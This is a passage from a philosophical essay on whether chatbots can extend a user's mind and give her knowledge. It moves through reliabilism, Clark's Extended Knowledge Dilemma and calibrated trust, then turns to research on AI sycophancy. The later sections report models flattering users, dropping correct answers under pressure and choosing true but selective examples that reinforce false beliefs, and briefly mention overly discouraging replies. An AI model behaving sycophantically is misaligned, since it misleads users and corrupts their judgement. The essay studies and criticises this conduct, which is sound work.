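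The elaborated hunch exposes a gap in Carter's definition, which concerns how a person acquired a belief. Ruth acquired hers before she opened the chatbot, so on a strict reading she meets the definition. But the hunch was fragile, and the weeks of elaboration may explain most of her present confidence. Sylvan suggests that competence can show in how a person keeps a belief as well as in how she forms it, which handles the hunch better. On this view, it matters whether Ruth would have dropped the hunch if a serious objection had come up. If she would have kept it anyway, the detailed case does not explain why she believes in the tax, even if she can recite it fluently. She may also misremember which arguments were originally hers.

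Ruth can reverse her decision to trust the chatbot in advance whenever she likes, and she can reject any particular answer. This makes her position different from that of the Truetemp who paid for his implant, though the two may seem alike. Much depends on how she made the decision. If she had compared the chatbot's past answers on policy with good independent sources, she would resemble the student who has reason to trust her professor. If she chose it only because the app was already on her phone, she would be closer to the man who approved his beliefs by flipping a coin.

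If Ruth has good reasons to trust the chatbot, they could support the factual part of her belief, such as how much the tax would reduce emissions. But to favour the tax, she also has to judge whether that reduction justifies making some people worse off. If one of those people asked her why it does, she could only report what the chatbot had concluded.

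## How reliable a tool must be to give its user knowledge

Ruth's belief about how far a carbon tax would cut emissions might be fully her own without being knowledge. Knowledge requires a true belief, and most philosophers add that the person must not be right merely by luck. The trust-and-glue conditions require neither truth nor the absence of luck, so Otto's notebook could be part of his mind and still be full of errors.

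A tool can also give someone knowledge without being part of her mind. A traveller who glances at a station clock learns the time, and nobody thinks the clock is part of her mind. But whether a tool can give someone knowledge may be connected to whether it can be part of her mind. Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, finds it odd to suppose that a tool could extend a person's beliefs but could not extend her knowledge.

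### Reliability and luck

According to internalism, a traditional view of knowledge, a person knows something only if she can identify, by reflection alone, the reasons that justify her belief. Palermos argues in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration* that this standard is impossible to meet for beliefs about the world. As David Hume showed, reflection cannot guarantee that the future will resemble the past, or that things are as they appear. If knowledge required such a guarantee, nobody would know anything from experience.

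Process reliabilism holds that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. The person need not know that the process is reliable, or have any opinion about it. Suppose Nadia's chatbot tells her, correctly, that the opened carton of egg keeps for two days. On this view, she knows it if her way of finding out usually gives her true beliefs.

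But the reliability of her way of finding out is hard to judge. A chatbot might be right nearly every time about oven temperatures, less often about how long a particular product keeps, and even less often about last month's change in the food safety rules. Counting all its answers together could make it look reliable on a kind of question it often gets wrong, so what matters for Nadia is how often it is right about questions like hers.

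A tool that is right most of the time may also fail to give its user knowledge if the user could easily have been wrong on this occasion. Carter and Pritchard (2019), in *The Epistemology of Cognitive Enhancement*, describe Ethan, who comes home to find his house on fire. He asks a woman in uniform what caused it, and she correctly tells him that it was faulty wiring. She is the fire officer in charge, but everyone else nearby in the same uniform is on the way to a fancy dress party, and Ethan would have believed any of them. Many philosophers deny that he knows the cause, because he could easily have asked the wrong person. Nadia is in a similar position if wording her question slightly differently would have produced the answer "four days". Carter and Pritchard think Ethan can still understand why his house burned down, since he grasps how faulty wiring starts fires. Nadia has only a number,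 so she lacks that kind of understanding as well.

Another problem is that people can be reliably right without deserving credit for it. In *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis*, Pritchard (2010) imagines Temp, who, unlike Lehrer's Truetemp, has no implant and reads a room's temperature from a thermometer. The thermometer is faulty, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match its reading. Temp is always right, but he does not seem to know the temperature, because the room follows the thermometer and not the other way round.

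Virtue reliabilism deals with Temp by requiring that a person reach the truth through her own cognitive ability. In *Virtue Epistemology, Enhancement and Control*, Carter sets out Ernest Sosa's version, which treats believing as a performance that aims at truth, much as an archer's shot aims at a target. A shot is accurate if it hits, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. Sosa holds that apt belief is knowledge. How reliable a skill must be depends on the standards of the activity, so there is no single percentage at which a source becomes reliable enough. Sosa also recognises a more demanding kind of knowledge, reflective knowledge, which requires the person to judge competently that her belief is apt.

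### What cognitive integration asks of a user

Virtue reliabilists then have to say which abilities count as a person's own, because being located in the head is not enough. John Greco imagines a rare brain lesion that makes its victim believe he has a brain lesion. The process is perfectly reliable, but the belief has no apparent source and makes no sense to him given everything else he believes. Greco also describes a careless student who picks the right method for a maths problem on a whim. The method is reliable, but she could just as easily have picked a wrong one.

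Greco's explanation is that neither process belongs to the person's cognitive character, the stable set of connected habits and abilities she uses when trying to believe the truth. Someone with such a character can be sensitive to reliability without thinking about it. In Greco's example, a person who clearly sees a cat asleep on the couch believes it is there, but when she half-sees something like a mouse run across the floor, she waits for more evidence. She treats the two experiences differently even if she has no opinions about how well her eyes work.

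Palermos builds on this by arguing that a person can gain knowledge from a process that is cognitively integrated, meaning that it works together with her other abilities so that she would notice if something were wrong. She may then accept what it delivers simply because she has no doubts about it, without checking each belief or being able to give reasons for it. The process must still be reliable, so wishful thinking does not give a person knowledge even if she has no doubts about what she believes.

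On this view, Nadia can learn from a chatbot without checking every answer, as long as she would tend to notice its mistakes. She wouldn't believe it if it told her that opened liquid egg keeps for three months, but she probably wouldn't notice if it said four days when the truth was two. Her integration with the chatbot therefore varies from question to question, and it tends to be weakest on the subjects she knows least about, which are often the ones she most needs to ask about.

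By Carter's test, a way of forming beliefs responds to reasons if the same method would lead the person to different beliefs given different evidence. Ordinary reasoning from experience passes the test, and hypnosis fails it. If Nadia accepts whatever the chatbot tells her, her beliefs respond to the evidence only as well as its answers do.

Pritchard considers a strong requirement, that a user's success in reaching a true belief be due mainly to her own abilities, and a weak one, that it be due to them to a significant degree. He prefers the weak one because the strong one would rule out much of what people learn from each other. For example, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar town and asks the first person she meets for directions. Her success is due mainly to the person who answers, but Pritchard thinks she comes to know the way. The town is not full of liars, and she would not have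 asked someone who was obviously a tourist or believed directions that were obviously wrong.

A chatbot user can gain knowledge in the same way, but only if her surroundings are as friendly as Jenny's. Jenny can recognise a tourist, but it is less clear how a user could recognise questions that her chatbot is bad at answering.

### The dilemma between endorsement and vigilance

Asking users to be alert to errors is hard to reconcile with counting the tool as part of the user's mind. Clark noticed this problem in Pritchard's retelling of the story of Otto, in which Otto realizes that his memory is fading and starts using the notebook to compensate. Pritchard regards this as a sign of intellectual virtue. Clark replies that he and Chalmers rather deliberately left such awareness out. People normally just remember, without treating their memory as something to assess. The more Otto thinks about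 whether his notebook is reliable, the less it works like memory and the more it looks like a tool he has to use carefully.

Clark calls this the Extended Knowledge Dilemma. Applied to chatbots, it runs as follows:

1. A tool is part of a person's mind only if she automatically endorses what it delivers.
2. A tool that makes mistakes gives her knowledge only if she is vigilant about those mistakes.
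3. Being vigilant means consciously assessing what the tool delivers, so a person cannot be vigilant about it and automatically endorse it.
4. Chatbots make mistakes.
5. Therefore, a chatbot cannot be part of a person's mind and give her knowledge in the same use. The better she checks it, the weaker the case for calling it part of her mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. All of the premises are open to challenge except the fourth, at least for now.

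A simple reliabilist will deny that knowledge requires vigilance. Fred Adams, a critic of the extended mind, points out that people given replacement lenses for cataracts trust what they see from the start and know nothing about how the lenses work, yet nobody doubts that they learn about the world through them. But a lens works in much the same way whatever its owner looks at, and she can easily tell that it is working, whereas a chatbot can be excellent on one question and poor on the next. The simple view also implies that Temp knows the temperature, which led philosophers to look for a better account.

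### Clark's answer: vigilance without awareness

Clark still requires vigilance but denies that it has to be conscious. He relies on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and uses its errors to improve the predictions. Expectations can be strong enough to override what the eyes take in. For example, the inside of a hollow face mask, viewed from a modest distance, looks like an ordinary face with the nose sticking out, because people have seen far more ordinary faces than hollow ones.

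A person who always saw what she expected would be in danger, so the theory includes a second mechanism, by which the brain estimates how reliable each source of information is in the circumstances and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. For example, it relies less on vision in fog than in good light. Clark calls this process sub-personal, meaning that it happens in a person's brain without her doing it or being aware of it.

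To show how this could produce knowledge, Clark changes the story of the faulty thermometer. Suppose the hidden helper takes every Wednesday off. Temp might notice that his plans tend to fail on Wednesdays and decide to ignore the thermometer on that day. Clark then introduces Temp2, who never notices the pattern. Over time her brain links signs that it is Wednesday, such as the date on her computer, with bad readings. On Wednesdays she looks at the thermometer but disregards the reading, without realising that she distrusts it. If the helper began taking Tuesdays off, her brain would slowly adjust.

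Clark argues that Otto's brain can give a notebook entry high or low weight, just as it does with a memory, while Otto just reads the entry and acts. Otto can therefore endorse the notebook automatically and still be sensitive to its errors. Clark describes this as a weak form of virtue epistemology, or equally as a sophisticated reliabilism in which the brain assesses the reliability of its own sources.

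This answer works for Otto if the theory of the brain is right, but it works less well for a chatbot's new answers. Temp2's brain can learn because her plans go wrong and she can tell from the date when to expect trouble. A false answer about the egg looks just like a true one, and if it is too cautious, Nadia throws away good egg and never finds out. Nadia's brain then has no feedback or warning sign to learn from. It might even learn the wrong lesson, since people tend to judge statements true when they are easy to read, and chatbots nearly always write clearly. The answer works better for her saved notes, because if the software returned the wrong mill, she would discover the mistake when she placed her order.

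Clark sees some use in conscious checking. When a calculator shows a number far from her rough estimate, a person can ask whether the device is faulty or she pressed the wrong key, but only if she can think about her own methods. People can also teach one another to test their sources. But he considers such scrutiny "simply icing on the cake" as far as having a mind goes.

### Other ways out

Palermos offers a compromise between conscious checking and the automatic checking Clark describes. The user does not normally examine the tool, but she can become aware that it is unreliable in certain circumstances. Clark thinks even this is too much to demand of a tool that extends the mind. But people's memories remain part of their minds even though they occasionally distrust them. Clark's earlier account of automatic endorsement also required only that the user not "usually" scrutinize the information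 critically, which seems compatible with a readiness to doubt it.

Readiness also has an advantage over automatic weighting, because a user can acquire it without suffering from the errors herself. Nadia could read that chatbots often get shelf lives wrong, and from then on look at the carton. But if she does this every time, she no longer automatically endorses the chatbot's answers about shelf lives. The compromise therefore lets a chatbot count as part of the user's mind only where checks are rare, and rare checks are safe only where the chatbot is reliable or its mistakes are obvious.

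A user could also check a tool first and trust it later. Clark says that active care counts against extension only "temporarily", and that most new tools go through an early stage in which people examine them. Nadia might compare her saved notes with her own records for three months and then stop checking. This works if the tool stays the same. But if the company replaces the model or changes how it selects notes, her evidence is about a system she no longer uses, and she may not have heard about the change.

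*Varieties of Cognitive Integration* (2020) defends cluster-model functionalism, which applies one account of integration to both mind and knowledge. The paper argues that this approach avoids crediting people with vast knowledge merely because they carry devices full of information. A shared account would explain why extended minds and extended knowledge tend to go together. But it would not make a chatbot's errors easier to notice, so users would still need some way to detect them.

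The remaining option is to accept the conclusion and stop counting the chatbot as part of the user's mind. A user can learn from a chatbot as Jenny learns from a stranger, or as a traveller learns from a clock, and lose nothing that matters to her by treating it as an outside source. This seems best for newly generated answers, since they fail the past-endorsement condition anyway. But defenders of the extended mind would then have to admit that the case for counting a chatbot as part of the user's mind is weakest for the most careful users.

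### Fluent writing and opaque systems

A user who treats a chatbot as an outside source still has to decide how far to trust it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the source's reliability on the question at hand. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that calibrated trust in chatbots is hard to achieve because users cannot see how the system reaches its answers and find those answers very easy to read and use.

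Opacity is not unusual in itself. A layperson cannot follow a climate scientist's models either. But the philosopher Alvin Goldman has described indirect signs that help a layperson decide which experts to believe:

- how good the expert's arguments seem
- whether other experts agree with the conclusion
- what other experts think of this one
- how often the expert has been right before
- whether the expert has interests or biases that might distort the advice

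Heersmink and colleagues think these signs are harder to use with a language model. A record of success in one field may not carry over to another, because models are likely to be less reliable on subjects that their training data covered thinly, and users do not know which subjects those are or what biases the data contain. Specialists understand most instruments well enough to confirm that they are working properly, but nobody can do this for every answer from a language model. Joshua Grindrod calls this lack an "epistemic responsibility gap".

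The ease of using a chatbot adds to the problem, because a practised user thinks about her question and not the software, much as an experienced carpenter thinks about the nail and not the hammer. Heersmink and colleagues also point out that chatbot answers look like testimony. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason not to, because intelligible speech normally comes from a rational source. Others think people need positive reasons to believe a speaker, but a confident and articulate manner can seem to supply those reasons, and a language model can write just as confidently when it is wrong.

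The examples Heersmink and colleagues give are now out of date. In March 2023, one of them asked ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1815, almost three centuries after his death. By July its answer was 1502. It also cited a 2018 article on the extended mind that does not exist. Current models are far more accurate, and many chatbots link to web pages that users can open. The argument about trust depends on a claim about how people react to fluent answers, not on these particular mistakes. Heersmink and colleagues support that claim mainly by philosophical reasoning, and they did not measure whether users trusted the answers too much.

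Researchers can test a system on thousands of questions whose answers they know and publish the results by subject. A user can learn from these results how often the system is right without understanding it, just as most people who trust a thermometer could not explain how it works. The results are less useful to her when her question differs from the ones the researchers asked.

Heersmink and colleagues recommend that chatbots show their sources and indicate how confident a user should be in an answer. They acknowledge that these reminders interrupt the conversation. A smooth conversation makes a chatbot resemble a part of its user's mind, but it also makes her less likely to ask whether the chatbot is right.

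### When the system is more accurate than its user

A person who trusts too little, like one who trusts too much, ends up with false beliefs, and she may be rejecting a source that is much better than she is. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported on a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

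Suppose a doctor and the system achieve those rates on the same 100 hard cases. The system gets 17 of them wrong. Even if she gets all 17 right, she is wrong in 64 cases that the system gets right. If she followed her own judgement whenever they disagreed, she would get 36 cases right instead of 83.

Vigilance would help the doctor only if she could tell when to overrule the system. If she could pick out exactly those 17 cases, she would get all 100 right. But a doctor who overrules the system whenever its answer surprises her will probably do worse than one who always accepts it, because the right answer to a hard case is often surprising. This is Matheson's puzzle about deference, with a machine as the expert. It is also a reason to doubt that a user's sense that something is wrong is a dependable guide. Cognitive integration lets the user and the tool correct each other, but when the user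 is much the weaker judge, most of her corrections may be mistakes.

The study evaluated a system built for diagnosis on simulated cases in which it could order tests, so the figures do not support trusting every chatbot on every medical question. A patient who describes her symptoms to a general chatbot may leave out the one that matters. But where the conditions are similar, the result gives a doctor the record of success that Goldman's layperson needs. A doctor who relies on the system because of that record is not trusting it blindly, even if she checks no individual answer. She is vigilant about the source and the kind of case, so she could meet Sosa's standard for reflective knowledge while accepting most answers without further thought.

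Relying on a source is also different from knowing it is right. A system that gets 83% of very hard cases right still misses about one in six. The doctor would be foolish to prefer her own guess, but it would be rash to say she knows the diagnosis before further tests confirm it. Calibrated trust here means being about 83% confident in the system's diagnosis and acting accordingly.

Even a correct diagnosis from a nearly perfect system might leave the doctor without the kind of understanding that Dana gained by working through De Morgan's rule. If the doctor only passes the diagnosis on, she may have trouble explaining it to the patient or deciding what to do if the treatment fails. Studying the system's reasons would take time, but she could still accept its answer.

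High accuracy can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Clark uses the philosopher Krist Vaesen's example of Sissi, who operates an airport baggage scanner. The work is boring and her attention can lapse, so new scanners occasionally project a false image of a suspicious object to keep her alert. A doctor who repeatedly sees the system proved right may likewise stop looking for mistakes. She might accept that risk if the system is much better than she is. But if she usually told it which diagnosis she favoured and its sycophancy led it to agree, its test results would be a poor guide to its accuracy in her practice.

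## Why sycophancy undermines reliability

Unlike most other faults in a source, sycophancy (telling users what they believe or want to hear) makes the answer depend on the belief the user wanted to check. For example, a diagnostic system that tends to repeat the doctor's own diagnosis may be right about most of her patients without adding anything to what she already thought.

### Sycophancy, politeness and ordinary error

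*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as endorsing a claim that the model would otherwise recognise as false, because the user appears to support it. This kind of error varies with the user's opinion, whereas a chatbot that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date whatever the user believes. Researchers can therefore test for sycophancy by asking the same question and changing only the opinion that comes with it.

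A chatbot should sometimes change its answer in response to a user, and never doing so would be a different fault from sycophancy. If Nadia, the baker, mentions that the label on her egg carton allows seven days after opening, she has supplied evidence. Her bare opinion is evidence too, though usually weaker. The same paper therefore treats factual sycophancy as a failure within ordinary updating, in which a user's assertion influences the answer more than its value as evidence justifies.

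A chatbot can be polite while standing by its answer, so politeness is not the same as sycophancy. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, put 210 questions about subjects such as health, law and history to 14 models. They then challenged every answer, right or wrong, with lines such as "That's completely false", and classified the 32,340 replies. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, for example with praise or an apology, but kept their original claim in 65%. About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those still kept the claim. An apology is therefore a poor sign that a model has changed its answer, and a user who takes it for a correction may misunderstand the reply.

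The models differed greatly in how often they dropped a claim altogether, from 0.8% of replies for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. More capable models were not consistently firmer. About 96% of first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a model that gave way on these questions was usually abandoning a true claim. The study included only one challenge per conversation, so it did not test how the models would respond to repeated challenges.

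A chatbot can also be sycophantic while disagreeing with the user. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her but tells her what she hoped to hear. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this social sycophancy, the general affirmation of users, their actions and their self-image. It is harder to detect than factual sycophancy because there is often no agreed answer to compare the reply with.

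### How training on approval produces it

Training on people's preferences can reward truth only as far as raters can recognise it. A rater who holds a false belief may mark down a reply that corrects her and prefer one that agrees, so approval is the least reliable guide to truth when the user is wrong. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people, and the models trained to predict their ratings, often prefer well-written sycophantic replies.

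OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that gave users' approval more weight. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

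Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and the users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. The company released it, then began to withdraw it on 28 April. The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured approval, which sycophancy raises. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it had not announced the update in advance. Anyone who had carefully checked ChatGPT's reliability in March was using a different system by the end of April and had not been warned.

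Training on preferences may not be the main cause of sycophancy in every model. Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good replies before they train it on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three tests of sycophancy to three small models, using versions that the developers had published from each stage of training. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

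This evidence counts against blaming users' preferences alone. Developers choose the example replies, and someone writing an ideal reply may well write an agreeable one, so approval could influence a model before anyone rates its output. But the three models learned preferences from prepared pairs of better and worse replies, so the study did not test feedback from users of a live product, which is the kind of signal OpenAI added.

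### What agreement is worth

Suppose Nadia is 60% confident that a second shop would make a profit in its first year. She tells the chatbot so, and it agrees. How confident should she be now? That depends on how likely the chatbot was to agree if she was right, compared with how likely it was to agree if she was wrong. This comparison is the likelihood ratio. Bayes's rule tells her to multiply her odds by it:

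new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if she is right ÷ chance of agreement if she is wrong)

Her old odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5.

- An honest source: the chatbot is right 80% of the time on questions like this, whatever she thinks. It agrees with probability 0.8 if she is right and 0.2 if she is wrong, a ratio of 4. Her odds rise to 6, which is a confidence of about 0.86.
- A source that always agrees: the chatbot was certain to agree whether she was right or wrong. The ratio is 1, and she should stay at 0.6.
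- A mistake about the source: the chatbot always agrees, but Nadia takes it for the honest source. She raises the subject three times and counts three agreements as independent evidence. She multiplies her odds by 4 three times and gets 96, a confidence of about 0.99.
- A source that agrees regardless half the time: the chatbot is honest in the other half. It agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if she is right, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if she is wrong. The ratio is only 1.5, and her confidence should rise to about 0.69.

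Nadia's three conversations would not justify a confidence of 0.99 even with an honest chatbot. If the chatbot misjudges her business once, it will probably make the same mistake again, so its second and third answers add much less evidence than the first.

Sycophancy does not weaken disagreement as evidence in the same way, because the half-sycophantic chatbot disagrees only when it is answering honestly. It disagrees with probability 0.1 if the user is right and 0.4 if she is wrong, so disagreement is still four times as likely if she is wrong.

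| Share of replies that agree regardless | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| A quarter | 2.1 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Half | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Three quarters | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| All | 1 | 0.60 | Never disagrees |

A user who suspects sycophancy should therefore discount the chatbot's praise and take its objections seriously, but she will hear fewer objections. When she is wrong, the honest chatbot tells her so 80% of the time, and the half-sycophantic one only 40% of the time.

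### How a good average hides the failures

Suppose 100 people each tell a chatbot what they think about some yes-or-no question, and 80 of them are right. The chatbots from the example would give the following numbers of correct answers:

| Chatbot | To the 80 who start out right | To the 20 who start out wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, right 80% of the time | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Agrees regardless half the time | 72 | 8 | 80 |
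| Always agrees | 80 | 0 | 80 |

All three chatbots are 80% accurate, but the one that always agrees never corrects anybody. If 90 of the 100 people had started out right, it would score 90% and look better than the honest one.

The honest chatbot is useful because its answers separate beliefs that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. It agrees with 68 of the 100 people, and 64 of those (94%) are right. Only half of the 32 people it disagrees with are right, so they have good reason to look again. The chatbot that always agrees leaves everyone with the same 80% chance of being right that they started with.

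Alnasser and colleagues point out that most evaluations consider only a model's first answer. If the questions also don't mention anyone's opinion, the measured accuracy may hold for users who keep their opinions to themselves but not for users who ask whether they are right.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. To isolate the user's influence, they took a model's own answer to a question and asked again, once with an added line of pressure from the user and once without it, then compared the results. In their main test, the models judged whether the narrators of 240 short stories had acted wrongly. Some lines of pressure stated the opposite opinion, while others challenged the model's answer without stating one.

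The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than the earlier Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more prone to overly discouraging "wet blanket" replies. In Huang and Zhang's test, a mild challenge changed Sonnet 5's verdict in an extra 4.0% of cases, compared with 15.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the figures were 25.5% for Sonnet 5 and only 2.9% for Sonnet 4.6. Whether the newer model looks less sycophantic therefore depends on what the user says to it. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, hardly changed its verdicts under either kind of pressure.

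Models also give way much more easily when they are unsure, which averages can hide. The opposing opinion moved Sonnet 5 by about 92 percentage points on the ten stories where its own answers were most divided, compared with 17.5 points where its answers had all agreed. It answered most of the stories decisively, which pulled the average down. People often want a second opinion on questions with no obvious answer, so the average may understate the problem where it matters most to them.

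The stories had no agreed answers, so a changed verdict was not necessarily a mistake, and Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems for this reason. When a user objected, Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more readily than correct ones. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more than wrong ones, mostly without showing any new working. A measure that only counts changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's errors.

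*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested how models respond when a user states a false belief. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model Qwen switched to the user's false answer in up to 56% of cases where its first answer had been uncertain. Reasoning raised this rate in all three models tested, though it also made them less likely to switch from a correct answer to an uncertain one.

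### True examples that mislead

A chatbot can mislead an agreeable conversation partner without a single false statement, simply by choosing examples that fit what she already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse this as a problem of sampling. A user has seen some data, d₀, and forms a hypothesis. An honest chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and give her a new example, d₁, drawn from the world. A sycophantic one gives her an example drawn from what her hypothesis predicts. If she takes it for independent evidence and updates by Bayes's rule, then on average, for any hypothesis h,

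E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The left side is the average probability that users give to h after seeing the new example, and the right side is the probability they gave it before. The two are equal because the examples only reflect the beliefs users already had. Users as a group get no closer to the truth, but each one keeps seeing examples that fit her first guess, so she becomes more and more certain of it.

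Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people using a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to discover the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the rule. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions between groups.

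| Chatbot's behaviour | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

About 94% of participants who used the ordinary chatbot ended with the wrong rule, yet as a group they had grown slightly more confident. Random sequences made people about five times as likely to find the rule, but much less confident. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, which may have inflated its success rate. But even if all the dropouts had failed, that rate would still have been about four times the ordinary chatbot group's.

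It is less clear that approval training caused this. In another group, the researchers told the chatbot to validate participants enthusiastically, and 11.8% of those participants found the rule, more than with the ordinary chatbot. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model may treat a stated hypothesis as a request for supporting examples. Flattery therefore seems not to have caused the harm here, though the effect on the user is the same whatever the cause. The puzzle was also abstract, took about five minutes and mattered little to participants, so it may be a poor guide to how people revise political or personal beliefs.

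### Spiralling in ideal reasoners

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what happens when a user's opinion and a chatbot's replies keep influencing each other. Their title refers to reports of users who developed delusions, but the model applies to any question with two possible answers. Each round of conversation goes as follows:

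1. The user states an opinion. The more confident she is in an answer, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot looks at two facts that bear on the question. Each fact points to the true answer with probability 3/5.
3. With a fixed probability, the chatbot replies sycophantically, reporting whatever would most increase her belief in the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
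4. She updates by Bayes's rule, and the next round begins.

The user starts out 50% confident in the false answer. The chatbot is not trying to convince her of anything in particular. But if early replies happen to push her towards the false answer, she becomes more likely to voice it, and the chatbot becomes more likely to support it. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

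This almost never happened to users who trusted an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm at every level. The feedback between user and chatbot therefore adds to the harm that false statements do by themselves.

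Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. When they limited the chatbot to true facts, spirals became rarer but did not disappear, since it could still choose the facts that suited the user. When they made the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic, spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user noticed the pattern and stopped believing the chatbot. The truthful sycophantic chatbot harmed this wary user more than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

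The trusting user is "ideal", as the title puts it, only in her calculations, because she starts from the false assumption that the chatbot picks its facts at random. She repeats Nadia's mistake about the source a hundred times. The wary user correctly understands the chatbot's possible strategies. By the laws of probability, someone in her position who starts at 50% can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one in a hundred conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. That small individual risk could still lead to a large number of mistakes across hundreds of millions of users.

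The simulation also leaves out things that protect people in ordinary life, such as friends, books and unpleasant surprises. It assumes one fixed rate of sycophancy, while Huang and Zhang found that the rate varies greatly with the question and what the user says. So the simulation shows how sycophancy could mislead careful people, but not how often it does.

### Conviction, apologies and trust

Cheng and colleagues measured how sycophancy affects people's judgements about their own conduct. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder recounts one example in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors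 should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit readers had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

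After a live conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who had used the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise, make things better or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where participants' conviction that they were right rose by 43% and 62%, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% and 28%. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better. In the live study, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

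A warm, human tone did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right, which again separates sycophancy from friendliness. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less than a reply supposedly from a person, but it influenced them just as much.

The live study has a weakness. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same title that they instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, regardless of what the user had actually done. The experiment therefore measures the difference between being backed and being blamed, and some participants in the critical group may have apologised for things that were not their fault. The imagined disputes are better evidence that sycophancy makes judgement worse, because the critical reply in those disputes matched what most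 readers thought. The researchers tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, so those figures do not describe current models either.

### What a sycophantic chatbot can still satisfy

Sycophancy does little to stop a chatbot from meeting the trust-and-glue conditions and may help it do so. A user who likes the replies will probably come back more often, making constant use more likely. Sycophancy doesn't affect ease of access. Agreement also raises trust, which should make automatic endorsement more likely, though Cheng and colleagues measured only how much people said they trusted the chatbot after a single session.

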